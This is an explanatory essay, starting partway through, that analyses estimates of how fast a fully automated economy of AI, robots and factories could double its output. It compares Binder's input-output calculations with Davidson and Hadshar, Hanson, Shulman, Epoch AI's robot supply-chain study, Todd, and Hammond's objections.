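The most obvious weakness is the assumption of fixed recipes, since no economy has ever made machinery a sixth of its output. Binder replies that the freedom to change methods can only help, so fixed recipes underestimate growth. This is convincing where firms can choose their methods, as with lighter equipment, but less so where growth itself makes production harder, which the calculation allows for only in mining. Leontief's steel forecast is encouraging, but it covered only five years in an economy that still depended on human workers.

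Using dollar figures instead of physical quantities does not by itself change the calculated growth rate. Suppose the price of steel doubles. Machine builders then spend twice as much on steel for each ton of machinery, but steelworks need half as much machinery for each dollar of steel. The two changes cancel, so the growth rate stays the same. Binder makes the general argument in the third part. The argument fails when one industry sells very different products, because a dollar spent on one may require much more capital than a dollar spent on another.

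Finer tables reduce that problem. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, going from 71 industries to 398 raises the three main rates, before lags and mining costs, from 0.57, 0.53 and 0.71 to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.79. But both versions use capital data for only about 70 industries, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of more detailed data on purchases. Finer capital data could raise or lower the rates.

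The way statisticians value capital may also make the estimated growth rate too high. Binder uses depreciated values, which put a ten-year-old lathe far below a new one even if it cuts as much metal. In an economy that doubles every year, most equipment is nearly new and costs its full price. If today's equipment has on average lost a third of its value but none of its output, the new economy needs 1.5 times the capital recorded in the data to produce the same output. In the two-industry example, that would lower growth from 0.57 to 0.44 even if nothing wore out.

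The coarse data may obscure chip-making more than any other industry. The capital records combine chip plants with other electronics factories, so the model treats a chip plant as needing no more capital per dollar of sales than the average electronics maker. A commenter under Binder's first post argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, though perhaps only after several doublings. Chip-making is very complex, its equipment takes a long time to deliver, and extra spending might not speed it up enough.

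Replying as djbinder, Binder said that chips make up a small part of the capital the economy needs, even with pessimistic costs, and that expanding the industry further can make up for long delivery times. He conceded that the problem might be hidden within a larger industry in the data. The case with tenfold costs is somewhat reassuring, because it multiplies all data-centre capital by ten and the economy still doubles in 1.5 years before lags, but it doesn't show how quickly the few suppliers of advanced chip-making tools could expand.

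*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who spent more than three years building AI for chip plants, is much less optimistic about the near term. The engineer estimates that if humanoid robots were available tomorrow, growth in chip output would rise only from 7% a year to 8.4–9.1% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to 16.8–18.2%, so output would still take more than four years to double.

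That forecast starts from today's plants and their equipment orders, whereas Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries. Both could be correct, in which case a slow start would delay rapid growth but would limit the long-run rate only if chip-making stayed slow after years of heavy investment.

A slow start in chip-making matters more if replacing a worker takes more computing. At Binder's central estimate, replacing 150 million American workers would take about 1.2 million servers, or 9 million AI chips. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the total would be more than 900 million chips. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could greatly slow growth, but expects that AI would soon become more efficient.

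## How much an automated economy would have to reinvest

The maximum growth rates calculated from input-output tables assume that people consume nothing. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and Binder notes that most of the remaining fifth only replaces worn-out capital. For a whole economy, the replication fraction is this reinvested share, measured in money.

### Why investment is low today

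Suppose an economy has $250 of capital, produces $100 a year, which is roughly the American ratio, and invests $20 of that output. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes $12.50, and the other $7.50 expands the capital stock by 3%. Investing $40 instead would expand the stock by 11% a year at first, but output would grow more slowly than capital because the number of workers would stay the same.

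In the textbook Solow model, where capital typically earns a third of all income, doubling the capital with the same workers raises output by only 26%. Output in the example would rise from $100 to $126 while wear doubled to $25, so output net of wear would rise from $87.50 to $101. Net output peaks at about $109, when capital is a little over four times its starting level, because beyond that point extra machines cost more to replace than they add to output.

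An economy that builds its own robots avoids this limit. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) cites Trammell and Korinek, who note that growth driven by capital typically requires machines that can readily replace workers.

### Growth when people consume part of the output

If an automated economy can grow at a maximum rate r, its yearly output net of wear is worth r times its capital. When it reinvests a share s of that net output, it grows at

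g = s × r

People receive the output that isn't reinvested. As long as the reinvested share, s, stays constant, consumption is a fixed share of output, so it doubles as often as the economy does.

The two-industry economy of steelworks and machine builders, whose r is 0.57, makes 850 tons of machinery a year net of wear. If half of that goes to people, the economy grows at 0.28 per year. The economy and the amount people receive then both double every 2.4 years.

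The table uses Binder's lower estimate of the maximum rate, 0.59 per year, which allows for construction lags and costlier mining. The second column counts replacements as reinvestment and assumes that 9% of capital wears out each year, the average if half of capital is structures, which wear out at 3% a year, and half is equipment, which wears out at 15%. Consumption is scaled so that the economy's net output at the start is 100.

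| Share of net output reinvested | Share of GDP reinvested, with replacements | Doubling time | Consumption at the start | Consumption after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.2 years | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 78% | 1.6 years | 25 | 2,090 |
| 50% | 57% | 2.3 years | 50 | 955 |
| 25% | 35% | 4.7 years | 75 | 328 |
| 10% | 22% | 12 years | 90 | 162 |
| 0% | 13% | never | 100 | 100 |

People who reinvest half of net output consume less at first than people who reinvest a quarter, but their consumption catches up in less than three years. With a maximum growth rate of 0.95 per year, every doubling time is about 38% shorter.

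In Binder's example, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, which is a growth rate of 0.42 per year. If "output" means output net of wear, the maximum rate must be about 0.83. This is close to Binder's results for factories running at emergency levels, before accounting for lags and costlier mining. If "half" means half of GDP, the doubling time is nearer 23 months. With the maximum rate of 0.59, reinvesting half of net output gives a doubling time of 28 months, or about 26 after accounting for the smaller effect of lags when growth is slower.

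The simple formula holds whatever people consume, if prices let every industry earn the maximum rate. At those prices, a ton of steel in the two-industry economy costs a third as much as a ton of machinery. People can take either 425 tons of machinery or 1,275 tons of steel a year, and growth is 0.28 in both cases.

Today's prices are different because interest rates are low. A $300,000 house that loses 3% of its value a year costs $24,000 a year at 5% interest, but it would cost $186,000 a year if the same capital could earn 59% in a factory. An economy that spent half its output on housing, counted at today's prices, would therefore grow much more slowly than the 50% row suggests.

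### How much people might choose to save

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the reinvested share using the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving in which a planner chooses between consuming now and consuming more later. Two numbers describe the planner's preferences: the discount rate, ρ, and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption makes an additional unit worth about a third as much.

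Reinvesting is worthwhile until its return, r, only just makes up for waiting and for the lower value of consumption to richer people. Those two costs are ρ and η × g, so the best growth rate is

g = (r − ρ) / η

In Binder's illustration, growth falls from a maximum rate of 0.59 a year to 0.32, which doubles the economy in 2.2 years, or from 0.95 to 0.57, which doubles it in 1.2 years. The economy reinvests 54% of its net output in the first case and 60% in the second. These results fit a discount rate of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. Binder also calculated higher maximum rates of 1 to 2 a year for production methods better suited to robots, and the same adjustment to those rates gives doubling times of about 14 and 6½ months.

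Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. With the maximum rate still at 0.59 and the discount rate at 10%, the economy doubles in 1.4 years and reinvests 83% of net output if η is 1, compared with 2.8 years and 42% if η is 2. With η at 1.5, raising the discount rate from 10% to 30% a year lengthens the doubling time from 2.1 to 3.6 years. The higher rate might describe a world at serious risk of war or catastrophe, where people doubt that they will live to enjoy the returns.

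Economists estimated these preferences in economies that grow by a few percent a year, where people did not face returns of 59%. The model also assumes that one planner runs the whole economy and has no rivals. Its results show what a moderately patient society would do under those conditions, so they are weak evidence about real societies.

All these rates assume that output per unit of capital stays constant. *Data-Driven Automation* shows that if this ratio rises with the size of the economy, a fixed saving rate gives faster and faster growth. Suppose each doubling of output raises output per unit of capital by 7%. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before, and in theory the economy would double infinitely many times in a period about 15 times as long as the first doubling.

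### The best route to fast growth

An economy with the wrong mix of industries can't grow at these rates, however much it saves. The United States makes far too little machinery to match the mix that grows fastest. Restaurants and hair salons can't make the missing machinery, so the few existing machine builders would first have to equip new ones.

By the turnpike theorem, the best long-term plan first moves an economy toward its fastest-growing mix of goods, keeps it close to that mix for most of the time, and turns to the goods people finally want only near the end. The starting mix and the final goal affect the beginning and end of the plan but hardly affect the middle. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, credits the theorem's name to the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors.

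The theorem also applies, under fairly general conditions, when people consume along the way. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* notes that the best path then matches the fastest expansion, apart from an initial adjustment.

The two-industry economy, for example, grows fastest when the machine builders have twice as much machinery as the steelworks. Suppose the steelworks start with 1,250 tons of machinery and the machine builders with only 250. Steel is plentiful, but there is little capacity to turn it into machinery, so the best long-term plan is to send all new machinery to the machine builders. Their stock grows at 0.9 per year, well above the economy's maximum of 0.57, while the machinery in the steelworks slowly wears out.

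After 2.3 years the mix of industries is right, and both grow at 0.57 per year from then on. Steelmaking capacity has fallen by a fifth by then. It takes 3.9 years from the start to reach twice its original level, but only another 1.2 years to double again.

A short plan can be different. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) quotes a warning from Samuelson and his co-authors that if the start and the destination are close together, "the best route may not touch the turnpike". If the owners of the two industries want only to double steelmaking capacity once, they should start sending new machinery to the steelworks after about 2.2 years, just before the mix is right. They then reach their goal in 3.2 years instead of 3.9. The switch comes one year before the end, as it does for a single factory that copies itself and then makes products.

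### The first doublings of the American economy

Binder applied the same idea to the United States, using a 71-industry version of the 2017 tables. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows, and consumption of every product must stay at or above today's level. The model is set up so that robots and AI can do all human work from the first day, but production methods do not change.

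The planner first builds up machinery and primary metals, which double within months because they start from a low level. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect. Since everything takes energy to make, utilities are also a reasonable measure of the size of the whole economy. The table shows how long utility output takes to double when the planner reinvests as much as possible and new capacity starts work immediately.

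| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Doubling time at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing included | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Robots and computing, emergency running | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its maximum rate in all three scenarios. The change of mix therefore delays growth by a few years at the start and has little effect afterwards.

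Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most. Most capital is making things people still need, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

### Why reinvesting more than 70% brings no extra speed

In further runs, the model limits gross investment, including replacements, to a fixed share of GDP. Consumption still can't fall below today's level, so the economy sometimes invests less than the limit allows. With emergency running and no lags, utilities first double in 2.6 years at a limit of 50%, in 3.8 years at 30%, and in under six years at 20%.

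Raising the limit on reinvestment above about 70% makes no difference to the first doubling. Machine builders and construction firms are already expanding as fast as they can, and the planner cannot turn the remaining services and consumer goods into factories, so people can consume them without delaying the doubling.

This ceiling should matter less later on. Once the economy has the right mix, capital goods make up more of its output, and under the growth equation each extra percentage point of GDP reinvested again raises growth. With a maximum growth rate of 0.71 a year and 9% annual wear, an economy that never reinvested more than 70% of GDP would eventually grow at 0.47 a year, doubling every 1.5 years instead of every year.

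In steady growth at the same maximum rate and 9% wear, reinvesting 20% of GDP gives a doubling time of about ten years. Utilities double sooner at first, probably because running existing power plants for longer hours raises output without new construction. That gain is available only once, so the next doubling would take more investment.

Construction lags slow the first doubling more than moderate saving does. The next table gives the time in years for the first and second doublings of utilities, with emergency running.

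| Limit on the share of GDP reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

A half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, while limiting reinvestment to half of GDP adds only 0.2 years. With plausible lags and saving rates, the first doubling takes about four to five years.

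These times are counted from the day machines can do every job. Investors might need a year or more to react, and the first automated building crews would probably be slow. But an economy close to full automation would already have shifted towards making robots, chips and power plants, which would give it a head start.

Holding consumption at today's level for long would require extraordinary restraint. In the run with no limit, the reinvested share of GDP passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. In one run where consumption starts growing after the first year, utilities take 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4.

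### Who decides how much to reinvest

The model calculates how fast industries can expand if they reinvest a given share of their output. That share is an assumption about human choices and can't be read from a production table. A military race could raise it, and attractive new consumer goods could lower it.

No real economy has a planner, but Binder expects high profits to have a similar effect. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The boom would shift resources toward investment, as a planner would, but investors without a common plan would probably build too much of some things and too little of others.

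Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with him, covers the related argument that competition makes choosing low growth unstable. Suppose two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.80 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. The first produces 2.2 times as much as the second after two years, and 55 times as much after ten.

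This gives the slower country a strong reason to save more, especially if countries can quickly switch production to weapons. But high saving is not inevitable, because the country that reinvests everything has to go without consumption for as long as the race lasts, and the slower one is still doubling every 21 months. Governments could also agree to limits, though each would have to trust the others to keep them. In a post about *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

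Reinvestment could also rise without anyone becoming more thrifty, if income moved to people who already save more. Suppose workers earn 60% of all income and save 5% of what they earn, while owners of capital earn 40% and save 35%. Together they save 17% of all income. If automation cuts the workers' share to 10%, total saving rises to 32%.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point where saving from the income of capital and artificial labour (AI and robots that do human work) can pay for further automation by itself. Before that point, automation depends partly on workers' savings, so it can reduce its own funding if it lowers wages too fast. In the example, owners' saving rises from 14% to 31.5% of income. If continuing to automate takes 20% of income, the economy reaches breakaway when owners'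 saving reaches 20%.

In the model, a shift of income towards owners can strengthen this funding even when the latest step of automation lowers total output. This result depends on owners saving the same fraction of a much larger income, which taxes or a change in habits could prevent. An economy could also meet the breakaway condition while growing slowly, because the condition concerns only whether the money is available.

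Rapid growth could begin without most people taking part. In a simpler version of Binder's calculation, investors put a fixed share of today's GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what Americans now invest in structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in around five years. If they invest 0.1%, it still doubles in around twelve years, because the automated sector's own growth soon far exceeds the yearly contribution.

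## Other estimates of robot and factory doubling times

Several methods, including Binder's production tables, give a doubling time of about a year. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, for an economy in which AI and robots do all the work but physical technology is otherwise no better than today's. Their figure describes how fast the robots and the factories that supply them can double together, so it implies a replication fraction close to 1. If half of the output went to people, the first doubling would take at least two years.

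### From a year to a few weeks

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster because manufacturers learn from experience. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If a robot that costs half as much also needs half as much machinery and machine time, the doubling time falls in proportion to the cost.

A commenter under their article estimates that hardware costs halve with every one to two and a half doublings of production. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), assumes slower learning, with costs falling 20% per doubling, as they have for solar panels. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year and that experience doubles each time the factory does.

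| Fall in cost per doubling | Second doubling takes | Doublings completed before one takes a month or less | Time needed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 4 | 1.9 years |
| 24% | 9 months | 9 | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 10 months | 12 | 4.7 years |

The assumption about experience suits robots, which manufacturers have made in small numbers, much better than it suits steel or concrete. An industry that has long grown by 3% a year has already made about 33 times its current yearly output. If its output began to double every year, its experience, measured as everything it has ever made, would take 4.6 years to double, and by then its yearly output would be 24 times as large. Robots could therefore get cheaper quickly while the mills and power plants that supply their production hardly improved.

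The same commenter thought that superintelligent AI would learn faster than Wright's law suggests. But learning ten times as much from each unit would have the same effect as building ten times as many. Costs would reach any given level about three doublings sooner and would still fall at the same rate per doubling.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. The case for doubling every week or faster depends on the last phase, which nobody has demonstrated at scale, and on the example of living things that already multiply that fast. Another commenter pointed to the energy payback time of solar panels, which keeps the doubling time above about eight months with today's panels. Doubling every week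 would therefore also require much lighter panels or another source of energy.

### Hanson's extrapolation and Shulman's payback times

The economist Robin Hanson estimates a doubling time of about a month in two ways, one of which extrapolates from past economic growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he divides the human past into three eras of steady growth. The economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the jump in growth rate from farming to industry at about 60-fold, and the jump from foraging to farming was about 250-fold. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and they don't show how much output people would reinvest.

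Hanson's other argument, which is closer to engineering, is that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and the economy grows slowly only because workers multiply slowly. If machines replaced nearly all the workers, he argues, the economy could double every month or so. He does not state a replication fraction here either.

A factory that buys its materials and parts could plausibly double in a few weeks, but its suppliers' equipment has to double too. Some factories would also take much longer. In 2022 the chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024). Even if it had paid nothing for materials or wages, it would have needed 17 months of revenue to buy the same plant and equipment again.

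An older growth model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), gives a more conservative estimate. In the model, the economy's growth rate rises by a factor of ten or more once machines do most jobs. At ten times the starting rate of 4.3% a year, the economy would double in just under two years.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave his estimate to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). He estimates that a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would at first take less than a year to produce an equal set, and would later take a matter of months.

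Shulman reasons that a $50,000 robot working around the clock might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, so it would pay for itself in months. He warns that this financial return will diverge from the speed of physical copying, partly because wages would fall once robots were plentiful. A better measure is how much equipment is needed to produce each new robot. A factory that lasts ten years can spread its cost over ten years of output, but if everything has to double in one year, that year's output must cover most of the cost. Shulman estimates that this makes capital about ten times as expensive per robot. He expects mass production, better technology and the end of wages to cut other costs by a similar factor.

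The tenfold increase is roughly right. When the economy doubles every year, a machine that wears out at 10% a year must earn about 79% of its price each year, eight times what wear alone would require. The offsetting tenfold saving is much less certain because it depends on engineering that nobody has done yet.

In the 2024 interview, Shulman gave separate payback times for the main components. An AI chip that costs $30,000 and does work worth $100 an hour pays for itself in 300 hours. The best solar cells already return the energy used to make them in under a year, or about two-thirds of a year for thin-film cells in equatorial deserts. After another tenfold improvement, he expects that energy supply could double in about a month. These figures can't be combined into one doubling time, because the first is measured in human wages and the second in energy. Both also assume that all of the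 machines' output goes toward replacing them.

Shulman uses biology to show that much faster copying is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours using sunlight, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger organisms are slower, and Shulman replied that wild animals spend much of their energy finding food. Chickens bred for meat and given unlimited feed grow larger than adult wild birds in six weeks, although hens need several more months before they can lay eggs. Humans are slow partly because each child has to learn everything again, while a new robot can start with a copy of existing software.

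The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. They all assume that machines can do essentially all the work, and they may not be fully independent, since Shulman told Patel that he had advised Davidson on an earlier model of AI progress.

### How fast manufacturers could make humanoid robots

Studies of supply chains start from existing factories and parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots people could make if demand suddenly soared. Their doublings are of yearly production, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. The replication fraction is therefore close to zero, and growth depends on steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy.

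Most components are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 level. Robots with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many reducers.

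Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when they expect production of about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Production would double every 9 to 12 months in the lower range and every 6.5 to 8 months in the higher one.

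Todd is more optimistic and assumes that car factories could be converted to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tons. If the converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make nearly a billion a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because carmakers took only a few years to switch to planes and tanks in the Second World War. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means doubling production every 3.6 months. Without the car factories, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow that much.

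A commenter on Todd's post objected that weight is a poor guide, because a robot's joints need much finer assembly and calibration than a car does, and guessed that the change would take 20 years. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessed that superintelligence could raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. Todd's path implies 10 million robots a year after three years, which is the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. The main disagreement is about the hundredfold increase after that, which their report does not cover.

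| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Share of output spent on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | robots and their factories | about 1 year, later days or weeks | near 100% implied |
| Hanson, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* | the whole economy | about a month | not stated |
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | robots, computers and factories | under 1 year, later months | near 100% implied |
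| Shulman, interviewed by 80,000 Hours | energy supply | about a month | all energy, implied |
| Denain and Rivière | yearly humanoid production | 6½–12 months after a surge in demand | near zero |
| Todd | yearly humanoid production | 3.6 months on average | not stated, near zero at first |

### Growth that has already happened

Some industries have doubled this quickly. The doubling times in the wartime rows below are calculated from Denain and Rivière's yearly growth figures. The figure for robots in use comes from the International Federation of Robotics, which counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier.

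| What grew | When | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber output | Second World War | 5 months |
| US tank output | Second World War | 6 months |
| US fighter plane output | Second World War | 8 months |
| Soviet tank output | Second World War | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shell output | war in Ukraine | 16 months |
| Humanoid robot output, 16,000 in 2025 | 2022–2025 | 6 months |
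| Four-legged robot output, 81,000 in 2025 | 2022–2025 | 10 months |
| Robot arm output, 570,000 in 2025 | 2022–2025 | 8 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 2024 | 8 years |
| China's capital stock | 2000s | about 7 years |

The fast rows each cover a single product, and many of these products started from a small base. Most of today's humanoids go to research or marketing, so Denain and Rivière consider their growth a poor guide to how fast useful robots would multiply. The slow rows cover machines that have already spread through large industries and, in China's case, a whole country's capital as it was being built up. On most estimates, China's capital stock grew by roughly 10% a year while the country invested more than 40% of its GDP.

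One industry can double its output quickly by taking machines, materials and workers from a much larger economy. When American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, they already had factories and much of the workforce. US tank output more than quadrupled in a year, but real GDP grew by at most about 19% in any year of the war.

Humanoid production could grow in the same way for some time. Shulman estimates that making 10 billion humanoids a year would take about a third of today's world economy. Production could double 19 times from its 2025 level before reaching that rate. Fewer than two more doublings would take up the whole economy, and from then on humanoids could multiply only as fast as the mines, power plants and machine shops that supply them. A closed system has this limit from the first day because it can't get the machines it lacks from outside.

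The time needed to build a factory affects both cases. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years, though carmakers can refit an existing one in six to ten months. For a self-copying factory that makes twice its own size in a year (q = 2) and puts all its output into copies, an eight-month build gives a doubling time of about six months, and a two-year build gives about ten months.

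### Work that still needs people

Samuel Hammond objects in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that even if most work is automated, the tasks that still need people will slow overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect: as machine-made goods get cheaper, spending and workers shift to those tasks.

Factories can't keep copying themselves if people still have to do even a small share of the work. If people do 5% of the work of making machines, output can grow only 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before everyone is working in those jobs. If they do 1%, the limit is 100-fold, or fewer than seven doublings.

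But only tasks that factories need have this effect. Hammond gives the example of baristas, whose wages rise because richer customers like to be served by a person. Coffee becomes more expensive, but steel mills don't slow down. Measured GDP might then grow slowly because of services, even while the number of factories doubled every year. Shulman doubts that even many services would stay human. A robot nanny, for example, could be available around the clock and draw on experience with millions of children.

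In the early years, AI could also direct people in the physical tasks that robots can't yet do. Shulman says most people work in offices or spend little of their working time on manual tasks, so billions of hands would be available. Their labor would help build the first robots but would not remove the long-run limit.

### The knife edge

Hammond's main argument concerns the growth model that most of these estimates share. In a standard production function, output is

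Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. The exponent α measures how much output rises when capital alone increases. If machines replace all workers, labour drops out and α becomes 1, which gives the AK model. If α is even slightly less than 1, growth eventually fades. If it is slightly more, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. Hammond doubts a forecast that depends on such an exact value.

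Over a limited number of doublings, the exact value matters much less. With a constant saving rate and no wear, the doubling time changes like this:

| α | At first | After 5 doublings of capital | After 10 doublings of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, as in economies with a fixed workforce | 1 year | 10 years | 102 years |
| 0.9 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| 0.95 | 1 year | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
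| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.05 | 1 year | 10 months | 8½ months |

The Earth has room for about ten doublings. By Shulman's figures, capturing 5–10% of incoming sunlight would supply 1,000 to 2,000 times the energy people use now, enough for 10 or 11 doublings. An α of 0.9 would therefore slow the expansion without preventing it, so the important question is whether automation brings α anywhere near 1.

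There is good reason to expect that it would, because a second complete set of mines, factories and robots should produce as much as the first. Fixed land and poorer ores would reduce α below 1. Hammond also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker's labor worth very little. But those workers arrive without new factories to work in, whereas an automated economy would add robots and factories together.

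Hammond also cites evidence that research is getting harder. Economists have found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This could undermine estimates in which better technology keeps shortening the doubling time, including the later stages of Davidson and Hadshar's. It hardly affects the starting doubling time of about a year, which assumes no new technology. Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They conclude that automating production alone would robustly raise growth, and that automating research as well would make growth accelerate.

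### Buyers and building permits

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Hammond raises a similar problem. If owners spend all their income on more capital, production exceeds consumption, profits collapse, and the economy ends up with the equivalent of China's empty cities.

During the expansion, the buyers are mostly other factories. Another reader compared the process to a computer game in which a player builds ever larger automated factories without any consumers to buy their output. This kind of growth is technically possible, but private investors need to believe that someone will eventually pay for the product. Shulman expects richer people to spend more on housing, medicine and safety, and governments to buy weapons and the industry behind them. If demand fell short, owners would reinvest less, and the economy would grow more slowly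 than its machines allowed.

Regulation could also keep growth well below the technical limit. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, which had working self-driving technology but still needed years to build cars and win approval before most taxis could be driverless. Shulman accepts that rich countries restrict construction heavily but thinks the rewards would change their behaviour. If the United Arab Emirates could raise its income a hundredfold by allowing factories that another country had refused, he expects that it would allow them and that others would follow. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage for this reason.

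According to the podcast summary that Grilo reposted, Binder's economy would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation". This is believable if regulation means slower permits, which act like a longer construction lag. A ban on building would instead lower the replication fraction directly, and we can't predict from a production table whether governments would impose one or for how long.

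Grilo objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is, and the same is true of most of the other estimates. Shulman did say in 2024 that such a transition was more likely than not to begin within 20 years, but that was a personal judgement and did not follow from his payback times. History gives some reason for doubt. One side in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that US growth stayed at around 2% a year through electrification, the chemical revolution and the arrival of computers.

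The economist Tamay Besiroglu replies in the same debate that AI could differ by substituting for human labour in general. Shulman suggests checking for this in the computer industry's revenue. Historically, each doubling of the world's computing power has brought only about a fifth of a doubling in that revenue, because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. If machines are becoming general substitutes for workers, each doubling of computing power should bring closer to a full doubling of revenue.
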